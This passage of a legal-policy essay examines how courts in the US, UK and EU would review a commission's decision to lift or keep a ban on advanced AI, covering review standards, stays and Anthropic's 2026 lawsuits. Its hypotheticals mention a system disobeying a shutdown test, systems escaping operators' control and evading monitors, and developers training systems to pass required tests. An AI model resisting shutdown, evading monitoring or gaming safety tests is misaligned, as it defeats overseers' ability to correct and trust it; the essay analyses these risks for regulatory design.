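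Marshall wrote for the four dissenters in *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Society* that Congress would have to act again before the executive would "finally be compelled to obey the law". He thought the secretary had used the certification step to recover the discretion over penalties that Congress had taken away. His objection has some force, because Congress passed the second law out of frustration that penalties were going unused.

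White relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. Judges today would decide for themselves what "diminish the effectiveness" means, but they could still conclude that Congress had left the judgement to the secretary.

An AI law saying that a commission "shall lift the ban when it determines that the conditions are met" gives the commission nearly as much freedom as one saying that it "may" lift the ban, because the duty arises only once the commission makes that determination. What triggers the duty therefore matters more than the choice between "shall" and "may". The table compares four wordings, assuming that a system has passed every required test and the commission has done nothing.

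| Wording | Effect on the ban | What the developer could get from a court |
|---|---|---|
| The commission may lift the ban if the conditions are met | It continues | Very little |
| The commission shall lift the ban when it determines that the conditions are met | It continues | At most, an order to make the determination either way |
| The commission shall lift the ban within 60 days of a passing report from an approved laboratory | It continues, unlawfully after day 60 | An order to lift it |
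| The ban ends 180 days after a passing report unless the commission objects | It ends on day 180 | Nothing, because the developer no longer needs an order |

The last two wordings protect developers from a commission that never decides. They also make the ban depend on the quality of the tests. If a developer had trained its system to pass them, a judge might have to order the commission to lift the ban even though the commissioners had good reason to distrust the result. Drafters who worry more about lifting the ban wrongly could write that the commission "shall not lift the ban unless" it has made particular findings. The safety group could then ask a court to enforce that duty, but the developer would have no duty to enforce.

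### When nobody decides

A government can also weaken a ban by not enforcing it, for example if the commission takes no action after the safety group reports a prohibited training run. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that it had never approved for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, because agencies have limited staff and must choose their cases. A challenger can overcome the presumption if the statute tells the agency when to act. The Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency had abandoned its duties. A commission that announced it would ignore the ban might fall into that category, but a slow and understaffed one would not.

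A developer whose application goes unanswered could ask a court to compel a decision under the APA, but *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits such orders to specific actions that the law requires. The alliance complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. A statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. The justices unanimously agreed that this duty was binding, but they refused to enforce it because the statute let the bureau choose how to comply and they did not want judges supervising its daily work. An instruction to "keep the ban under review" would probably be unenforceable for the same reason, but a duty to decide each application within a year would be specific enough.

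If there is a duty but no firm deadline, American courts ask whether the delay is unreasonable, using six considerations from a 1984 case known as *TRAC*, after the Telecommunications Research and Action Center:

- Agencies should decide within a time governed by a "rule of reason".
- A timetable in the statute may show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
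- A court should consider what other work the agency would have to postpone.
- It should consider who suffers from the delay and how badly.
- It need not find that the agency acted in bad faith.

Both sides in a dispute over an AI ban could invoke health and welfare, which would normally favour speed. A resident who is ill needs a treatment soon, while her neighbour wants the commission to take as long as it needs. Courts often tolerate delays of several years, but they sometimes intervene. In 2017, a federal appeals court gave the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days to propose a new lead-paint standard, eight years after the agency had agreed to consider one.

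EU law has a separate procedure for inaction. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a challenger must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the challenger has two more months to sue. Sweden used this procedure to obtain a ruling in 2015 that the European Commission had unlawfully missed a deadline for setting criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. The procedure covers only silence, so an institution can end the case by refusing outright. The challenger must then contest the refusal under the stricter rules on standing, though a barred developer would at least be able to challenge the reasons given for it.

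### Clauses that exclude the courts

Legislators may try to make a certification decision final by forbidding judges to review it, but British courts resist such clauses. In the best-known recent example, *Privacy International* (2019), a campaign group challenged a ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. The tribunal had held that a minister could authorise computer hacking under broadly worded warrants. By statute, the tribunal's decisions, including those about its own jurisdiction, were not to "be liable to be questioned in any court".

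The Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the High Court could still correct the tribunal's legal errors. Lord Carnwath, following a line of cases that began with *Anisminic* in 1969, held that Parliament would need to use much clearer words to prevent such review. Lord Sumption, dissenting, saw less danger because the tribunal was itself a judicial body that reviewed officials' actions. An AI commission would not be such a body, so courts would be more likely to review its decisions despite a similar clause.

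A narrower and more explicit clause could prevent judicial review. In 2022 Parliament barred most challenges to the Upper Tribunal's refusals of permission to appeal, with exceptions for bad faith and serious procedural unfairness. Judges have applied that clause as written. Parliament can also settle a disputed fact by legislation. After the Supreme Court found in 2023 that Rwanda was not a safe country for asylum seekers, an Act of 2024 required judges to treat it as safe, though a later government dropped the policy. Parliament could likewise declare that the conditions for lifting an AI ban were met, regardless of the test results. ControlAI's draft contains neither kind of provision, so challengers could bring an ordinary judicial review in the High Court.

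American courts also presume that review is available. In the whaling case, the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing evidence" that Congress wanted to prevent it. The wolf clause met that standard, but Congress must be even clearer to exclude constitutional claims. Drafters should be wary of excluding review only for decisions to lift a ban, or only for decisions to retain one, since a commission can make either decision wrongly.

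### Which court, and for how long

If an American statute doesn't name a court, an APA challenge normally starts before a single trial judge, and the loser can appeal to a federal appeals court. Many regulatory statutes instead send challengers directly to an appeals court, usually with a 60-day deadline to file. Three judges then decide the case on the documents the agency had before it. Direct review is quicker and prevents conflicting trial-court rulings. It suits a certification decision, because most of the evidence should already be in the commission's files. A trial court is better when facts are missing or the challenger suspects a hidden motive, because it can hear witnesses and order officials to hand over documents. Under *TRAC*, an appeals court that reviews an agency's final decisions also hears complaints about the agency's delay.

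Deadlines matter as much as the choice of court. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. Claimants generally have six years to sue the federal government. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this period starts when the rule first injures the claimant, so the truck stop had sued in time. Justice Jackson warned in dissent of a "tsunami of lawsuits", because anyone who wants to challenge an old rule can set up a new company.

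Under that general limit, an agency rule retaining an AI ban would never be completely safe, because every newly founded AI company would get its own six years to challenge it. In theory a newly injured resident could also challenge an old decision to lift the ban, but by then developers would have built the systems, and winning would be worth much less. *Corner Post* therefore makes a decision to retain a ban less secure than a decision to lift one. Congress can avoid the problem by setting a deadline that runs from the commission's decision, as it has in many direct-review statutes. European limits are already short. A claimant in England must act promptly and within three months, and a challenge to an EU decision is normally due within two months.

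A party can sometimes dispute an agency's reading of the law even after a short deadline for review has passed. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a chiropractic practice sued a healthcare company over unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The lower courts thought they had to accept this reading because only an appeals court could review the agency's orders and the deadline for seeking review had passed. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling six to three that, unless Congress provides otherwise, a trial court hearing an enforcement case must interpret the law for itself while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

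The rule in *McLaughlin* benefited a claimant, but it helps defendants as well. Suppose the AI commission decides that the ban covers any system able to work unattended for a week. A developer could miss the deadline for challenging that definition, build such a system, and argue when prosecuted that the commission had misread the statute. The developer would risk heavy penalties, and the public would also be at risk because the court would settle the meaning of the ban only after the system existed. British law allows similar defences. In 1998 the House of Lords held that a man prosecuted for smoking on a train could argue that the railway's smoking ban was invalid, though it rejected his argument.

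Congress can expressly bar such arguments, as it did for some rules under the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court upheld a comparable restriction in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a prosecution for selling beef above the wartime price limit, because traders could have challenged the limit earlier in a special court. An AI statute could include a similar bar if developers had a real opportunity to contest the definition before building anything.

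### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recently tested several of these rules. It refused to let the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. These measures restricted whom Anthropic could sell to, but not what it could build. An AI ban would go much further, but the company faced the same preliminary questions about who had made each decision and which court could review it.

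The department made the formal designation under two statutes, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. On 9 March, it petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington and sued in a California trial court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the California case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin held that the designation under the first statute, section 3252, was unlawful. That section covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no basis for suspecting covert sabotage by a company that had argued openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

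Lin held that Hegseth's post was a reviewable decision. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. She answered that he had announced an immediate prohibition and never withdrawn it. If informality made a decision unreviewable, officials could avoid the courts by ignoring the required procedure. On that reasoning, if the head of an AI commission declared online that the ban was over, that might already be a decision the safety group could challenge.

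Lin treated the president's order differently, quoting *Dalton* to reject the claim that he had acted without authority. However, Anthropic won on its constitutional claims of free speech and due process, and Lin directed the remedy at the agencies because the president was not a defendant. Anthropic also won a statutory claim against nine agencies that had issued orders cutting it off. It lost the same claim against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the documents did not show that those agencies had reached a final decision.

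On 25 September the Washington court reached the opposite result on the second statute, section 4713, upholding that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that the definition of a risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, since section 4713 did not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, carried by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

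Neither ruling cancels the other. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying with the section 4713 designation, even though the California court has permanently blocked the other designation. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

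*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government had to win only once. The same would be true of an AI ban that rested on two statutes with separate routes to court, because a developer would have to defeat both prohibitions before it could build. Drafters who want one clear answer should put the ban in a single statute.

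## How closely judges examine a scientific safety judgement

Once a court can hear a challenge, the result depends heavily on the standard of review, or how closely the judges examine the decision. Judges will uphold most certifications if they accept any answer a reasonable expert could give, but they will cancel many if they check every calculation, because few thousand-page technical reports are free of mistakes. American and European courts say they leave science to the experts, but both have overturned safety decisions when officials ignored evidence or misapplied a statute.

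### Repealing a safety rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American court sets aside a decision that it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious". Justice White explained this test in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit devices that protect people who don't buckle up, either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Its safety agency estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, with the car industry in trouble, the agency repealed the order before it took effect. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The agency said it could no longer predict even a five-point rise in seatbelt use, and that so small a benefit would not justify a cost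 of $1 billion. Insurers challenged the repeal in court.

The manufacturers argued that judges should review a repeal as leniently as a refusal to make a rule. White rejected this because an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgement. Judges apply the same test to repealing a safety rule as to adopting one, so an AI commission would get no easier treatment for lifting a ban than for imposing one.

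White described four faults that normally make a decision arbitrary. Each could arise in the hypothetical certification:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The commission might have lifted the ban to help domestic firms catch up with foreign ones, under a statute concerned only with safety.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The safety group would say this about the shutdown test that the commission's report never mentions.
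- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence. The report might claim that every system obeyed its shutdown command, when the commission's files show that one did not.
- Its conclusion is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it. Challengers rarely win on this ground alone.

The car-safety agency had committed the second fault. If automatic belts didn't work, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but it did not mention that option in its explanation. All nine justices agreed that this was arbitrary. The manufacturers' lawyers offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but judges consider only the reasons the agency itself gave. The AI commission likewise could not wait until the safety group sued before explaining the shutdown test.

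The justices divided five to four over the belts. Surveys had found that automatic belts more than doubled usage, but White accepted that the agency could discount this finding because the drivers surveyed were not typical. He objected that the agency had overlooked inertia, because an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. He wrote that an agency can repeal a rule because of serious uncertainty, but it cannot just recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has, and generally why it is acting before looking for more. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the dissenters on this point, thought the explanation adequate. He added that a newly elected administration may reasonably reassess the costs and benefits of existing rules.

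The insurers won only a reconsideration. The department then adopted another passive-restraint rule, which took effect in stages from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief.

In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009), Justice Scalia rejected some lower courts' view that the airbag case requires an especially good explanation for any change of policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided in 2004 that a single one could break the law. Five justices upheld the change. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not convince a court that the new policy is better. It owes a fuller explanation if its new findings contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

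If the AI commission refused to lift the ban one year because no shutdown method worked reliably, then certified the next year that one did, it would have to explain how the evidence had changed. The rival firm could also complain that it had built its business around the ban, but that argument looks weak when the statute always provided for the ban to end.

Scalia also wrote that courts should not insist on evidence nobody can obtain. The broadcasters wanted proof that stray swear words harm children, but no one could deliberately expose some children to them for years while shielding others. An AI commission likewise could not release uncontrolled systems to measure how often they cause disasters. This helps the commission whether it lifts or retains the ban, since neither the developer nor the safety group can demand that experiment.

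### Deference at the frontiers of science

American judges are most lenient when an agency predicts something that nobody can yet measure. Justice O'Connor gave the usual statement of this principle in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would never leak. It admitted that water might enter a burial site through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, but it thought safe burial likely and the remaining uncertainty too small to affect any plant's licence. An appeals court called the assumption a self-evident error if the commission meant it as a finding that long-term storage posed no significant risk, but the Supreme Court upheld the assumption by eight votes to none.

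O'Connor's best-known reason was that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". Government lawyers defending an AI certification would surely cite that sentence. The safety group could reply with her other two reasons. The assumption had a limited purpose and was not used to choose a burial site or a disposal method. It was also one figure in a table that deliberately overstated other releases, including gases escaping before the site closed. An AI certification would end the ban, so its purpose would not be limited in that way. The safety group would ask whether the AI commission had been as cautious elsewhere in its analysis and as frank about what could go wrong.

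Nobody has been able to check the nuclear prediction fully, because the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power stations. That is why a company wanted to store the fuel temporarily in West Texas.

### When the statute requires more

Judges examine the evidence more closely when a statute requires an agency to prove something before it restricts an industry. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration lowered the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

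Justice Stevens wrote in the main opinion that the agency first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. The agency did not need scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if this risked protecting workers too much. In 1987 it adopted the one-part limit again, this time with estimates of the risk.

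A barred developer could use the Benzene case if the AI statute required the commission to find a significant risk every few years to renew the ban. The commission could not then renew the ban just because nobody had proved advanced AI safe. But Stevens noted that Congress sometimes makes the party who wants to use a substance prove that it is safe. A ban that lasts until the commission finds certain conditions met does much the same, so the developer would have to show that the evidence satisfied those conditions.

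The asbestos ban fared worse, and a federal appeals court overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had spent ten years on the ban, and an expert panel had reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 the agency prohibited almost all asbestos products, estimating that this would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of calculation, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and Judge Smith wrote that the agency therefore had to justify a total ban more fully than any other measure.

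The agency had compared a world without asbestos with one with no further regulation. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost. Smith also noted that, by the agency's figures, the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, but it had stopped counting after thirteen years and treated any lives saved later as an "unquantified benefit". It had refused to consider the harm from replacement materials, some of them known carcinogens. For some products, it relied mostly on exposure estimates and disclosed the method behind them only after the hearings ended.

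Smith thought he had to examine the agency's decision more closely because the act required "substantial evidence", which he considered a stricter test than the usual one. Other courts doubt that there is much difference. Scalia, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1984 that the two tests require the same factual support. The words "least burdensome" probably hurt the agency's case more, because they required it to reject every milder option before it could ban anything. If an AI statute contained the same words, the developer would argue that the commission had compared the ban only with no regulation, and had never estimated the risk under licensing and inspection. The safety group could use a different part of the ruling to object if the commission revealed its risk model only after its hearings had closed, because outsiders would have had no chance to find mistakes in it.

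The asbestos ruling left the ban in force only for a few felt, board and paper products and for new uses, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Its effects went well beyond asbestos. Rothschild (2024), writing in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, describes the act as long considered a dead letter after the agency's defeat. Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States. Industry, labour and health groups challenged the new rule. The same appeals court heard the case in June 2026 and asked the challengers for evidence of standing, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026). A government lawyer told the judges that if the agency could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical, according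 to ADAO (2026), an asbestos campaign group and one of the challengers.

### Questions of law and questions of fact

The Supreme Court now distinguishes more sharply between an agency's reading of a statute and its assessment of the facts. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six justices abandoned the *Chevron* doctrine, so judges now interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for instance with a word like "appropriate", and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave reasons. The ruling did not change how judges review findings of fact.

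If a statute let the AI commission lift the ban once the risk of "catastrophe" was low enough, judges would decide what "catastrophe" means, even if the commission called its own definition a scientific judgement. The definition might decide the case, because an accident that kills a million people is presumably more likely than one that kills everyone.

The Supreme Court has recently told lower courts to interfere less with agencies' factual judgements. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil from the Uinta Basin in Utah. The environmental report ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to defer to an agency's choices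 about how far to trace a project's effects, as long as they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He cited *Baltimore Gas* for the view that scientific predictions deserve the most deference.

The railway and nuclear-waste cases arose under a statute that requires agencies to study environmental harm but allows them to go ahead regardless. An AI statute that forbade lifting the ban unless the risk was below a stated level would give judges a firmer requirement to enforce. Even so, the commission could cite *Seven County* to defend leaving some distant effects out of its study, such as what foreign developers might do with stolen weights.

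### The European approach

EU courts normally overturn a complex scientific decision only if the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. They combine this with the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a possible danger before scientists have established how serious it is. The two together make a ban easier to defend than in the asbestos case. (The International Court of Justice has also limited itself to asking whether a scientific programme was reasonable, in its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling.)

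In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the company challenged an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Governments feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had asked for the ban, but the court now called the General Court upheld the ban. It held that officials need a proper scientific assessment first and cannot ban something because of a purely hypothetical risk, but don't have to wait for proof of harm. They can also reject their scientists' advice, as long as they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

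In 2013, the European Commission restricted neonicotinoid pesticides to protect bees. Bayer argued in *Bayer CropScience v. Commission* (2021) that the Commission had acted without a full risk assessment. The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal, holding that officials cannot be expected to produce an exhaustive assessment when they are acting because the science is uncertain. If an EU body retained an AI ban for a similar reason, the developer would have trouble overturning the decision.

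Regulators must still do careful work under the principle. In 2018 the General Court annulled most of the EU's restrictions on another pesticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed their economic and environmental consequences. Judges have also examined technical details. In 2022 the same court annulled the classification of a titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen because the expert committee had used the density of single particles when it should have allowed for the lower density of the clumps they form. The Court of Justice left that annulment in place in 2025.

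EU judges can cancel permissions as well as bans. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the General Court to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. The Commission's file contained no assessment of published research on a possible link with Parkinson's disease, and the judges held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about safety can be enough to rule out approval. A member state that found an AI system had been certified without a shutdown test would have a similar case.

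### A one-in-10,000 finding

Suppose the statute allows the commission to lift the ban only if it finds that the yearly chance of a catastrophe will be below 1 in 10,000, and the commission makes that finding. American nuclear regulators use the same figure as a goal for the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure records of pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for advanced AI. If catastrophes struck at random, it would take about 30,000 years without one to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below the limit, so the commission's number has to come from a model.

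Say the model multiplies three estimates: a 1 in 100 chance that some system tries to escape its operators' control in a given year, a 1 in 20 chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 1 in 20 chance that the shutdown command then fails. The result is 1 in 40,000, well below the limit. But the result would exceed the limit if the shutdown command failed more than one time in five, and the omitted test suggests that failures may be common. The commission also measured the two safeguards separately, although a system clever enough to fool its monitors may be better than average at resisting shutdown. If such a system resisted half the time, the yearly chance of an escape would be 1 in 4,000.

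| Subject | What judges could ask | What they would leave to the commission |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Did the report deal with the shutdown test? | How much weight the test deserves |
| The method | Why did the model treat the two safeguards as independent? | Which of several defensible models to use |
| Dissent | Did the commission answer experts who put the chance at 1 in 100? | Whose estimate to believe |
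| The statute | Does the figure cover all developers together, as the wording requires? | How many developers will build such systems |
| The number | Does it follow from the commission's own estimates? | Whether the true chance is 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 4,000 |

A court can have considerable influence without choosing a number. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended a federal air-pollution plan because they found that the agency had probably not adequately answered one objection. The AI commission would have to answer far more objections, some from eminent scientists. But judges can only ask about evidence they have seen, and the commission may withhold some test results because they are secret or dangerous to publish.

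If the safety group won, the commission could explain that the shutdown test used an old system, defend its assumption about the safeguards, and certify the same figure of 1 in 40,000. The judges would probably uphold the new decision, even if most of them privately thought the figure was too low.

### When the condition is a scientific consensus

Some advocates want the end of a ban to depend on scientists' opinions rather than on a numerical risk threshold. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Researchers can survey opinion far more easily than they can measure the chance of a catastrophe, and a court could check a survey's sample, questions and response rate.

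After *Loper Bright*, American judges would decide what "broad" and "scientific" mean unless Congress had clearly left that to the commission. They might have to say whether 70% agreement is broad enough, whether economists count as scientists, and whether to exclude scientists who own shares in AI developers. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% under one wording and 10% under another.

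Under American drug law, a drug can avoid the normal approval process if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe and effective. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that this consensus must rest on substantial evidence, so a manufacturer cannot rely on favourable opinions alone. Lower courts have not required unanimity, but they have treated a genuine dispute among qualified experts as enough to rule out general recognition. If judges read an AI statute the same way, a small number of credible dissenters could keep the ban in force indefinitely.

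A consensus can also be wrong. The safety group could attack the commission's reasoning about the shutdown test directly under the 1-in-10,000 condition, but under a pure consensus condition the commission could reply that most scientists knew about the test and were not worried by it. The statute should therefore define the experts, the question and the required majority in advance, and require a separate finding about the evidence.

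### Should lifting face stricter review?

Congress could replace the single test from the airbag case with a stricter one for lifting an AI ban. A good reason to do so is that a court may be unable to undo a mistaken lift. Estimates of small probabilities are also unusually vulnerable to mistakes in the reasoning behind them, as Toby Ord and two colleagues argued in 2010 about safety studies of particle colliders. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the commission's method is flawed, and that the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 20 if it were. Even if the yearly chance is only 1 in 10,000 when the method is sound, the overall yearly chance is about 1 in 1,700, roughly six times the limit.

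But the asbestos ruling shows a risk of demanding review, which is that an agency that expects to lose in court may stop acting. A commission in that position could leave the AI ban in force for decades without ever deciding that it should continue. Stricter judges would also find faults in a report more easily than dangers in an AI system.

It seems wiser to build the extra caution into what the commission must find and keep the same standard of review for both decisions. The statute could set a lower limit on the risk, place the burden of proof on the developer, and require the commission to include the chance that its own method is wrong. Judges could enforce that last requirement without making the estimate themselves. They should also apply White's rule about uncertainty to a refusal, so that the commission could not refuse every year merely because the science was unsettled.

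### Courts or expert tribunals

Judges have long disagreed about how closely they should examine scientific evidence. In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, Judge Bazelon of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that judges without technical training were "dangerously unreliable" reviewers of such evidence. He wanted them to focus on whether the agency had used fair procedures. His colleague Judge Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly. Two years later the Supreme Court stopped judges from requiring agencies to follow extra procedures of the judges' own devising, which left them mostly to review the agency's reasoning, as Leventhal had proposed.

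An expert tribunal hearing a merits appeal could replace the commission's number, which neither judge thought a court should do. Tribunals that combine lawyers and technical experts already exist. The boards that hear disputes over American nuclear licences usually consist of a lawyer and two technical members. The European Chemicals Agency's appeal board also has legal and technical members, and it can exercise the agency's own powers. In 2019 the General Court held that the board's review of scientific findings is not limited to manifest errors.

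In the hypothetical, an ordinary court could notice that the shutdown test was missing. A tribunal would be better at judging whether the two safeguards are independent, because its members could question the engineers, order another test and run the model themselves. It could also examine secret results without anyone first having to teach a judge about machine learning.

The weakness of an expert tribunal is that few people are suitable to sit on it. Many of those who understand AI systems best work for developers, used to work for them or hope to, and others have campaigned for the ban. A government that wanted a particular answer could appoint people known to favour it. And if the tribunal puts the risk at 1 in 8,000 after the commission put it at 1 in 40,000, the tribunal's estimate is not necessarily right.

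The statute could instead require both the commission and the tribunal to agree before the ban ends. If each wrongly approved one unsafe system in twenty, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only one in four hundred. Their mistakes would be related, though, if the members had trained in the same laboratories and relied on the same tests. Requiring agreement would also let either body block a justified decision to lift the ban, so it makes sense only if wrongly lifting the ban is much worse than wrongly keeping it. If the drafters do not believe that, the tribunal should be able to overrule the commission whether it lifts the ban or keeps it, with a further appeal to a court on questions of law.

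## Whether the ban stays in force while a challenge is heard

A court may need a year or more to rule on the certification, but the ban in the hypothetical is due to end on day 90. In the United States, it would end on schedule unless a judge ordered otherwise. In some European systems, filing an appeal automatically stops the decision from taking effect.

### Stays and preliminary injunctions

A stay would suspend the certification, whereas a preliminary injunction would order a particular party to do something, or stop doing it, until the court gives judgment. The safety group would probably ask for a stay, because the APA lets a court postpone when an agency's decision takes effect. Filing a case rarely postpones a decision by itself. *Seeking a Judicial Stay of Removal in the Court of Appeals* (2012), a guide for immigration lawyers, warns that the government can deport someone whose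 case is still pending.

The usual test for a stay comes from such a case. Jean Marc Nken, from Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while he fought his deportation. Chief Justice Roberts (2009), in *Nken v. Holder*, told courts to ask four questions:

- Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
- Will it suffer irreparable injury without a stay?
- Would a stay substantially injure the other parties?
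- Where does the public interest lie?

The first two questions matter most. The test for a preliminary injunction is similar and comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because they believed it injured whales and other marine mammals. The Navy answered that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented injury. The Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm in any case. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), the ruling rejected a "sliding scale". Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, did not think the Court had rejected it, and appeals courts still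 disagree about whether it did.

The safety group could probably make a strong showing about the shutdown test, but it would struggle to establish that irreparable harm is likely before judgment. A catastrophe would be irreparable, but even an expert who puts the yearly chance of one at 1 in 100 does not think it likely in that time. The government could also argue, as the Navy did, that a delay would endanger national security.

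The group might instead argue that it would lose the benefit of a proper decision. A similar argument did not stop the release of radioactive gas at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed the plant's operator to release gas left over from the previous year's accident, but opponents wanted a hearing first. According to OpenJurist's *Sholly v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused an emergency injunction on 26 June. The operator finished releasing the gas in July, and in November the same court held that the opponents had been entitled to a hearing.

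Even if an application succeeds, a higher court may put the resulting order on hold. In April 2023 a Texas judge suspended the approval of mifepristone, the abortion drug whose loosened rules led to the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on standing. An appeals court narrowed his order to the looser rules, and the Supreme Court then put the whole order on hold. The looser rules stayed in force for the 14 months until the challengers lost. The justices gave no reasons for the hold, which is normal for emergency applications, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, has complained. A similar order, also given without reasons, could suspend an AI ban or keep it in force for a year.

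A stay would do very little for a developer challenging a refusal to lift the ban. Suspending the refusal would leave the statutory ban in place, so the developer would need an order allowing it to build before its challenge was decided. The developer is better off if officials imposed the ban themselves, because a judge can then suspend the ban directly. Judges have suspended two moratoria on energy projects in this way.

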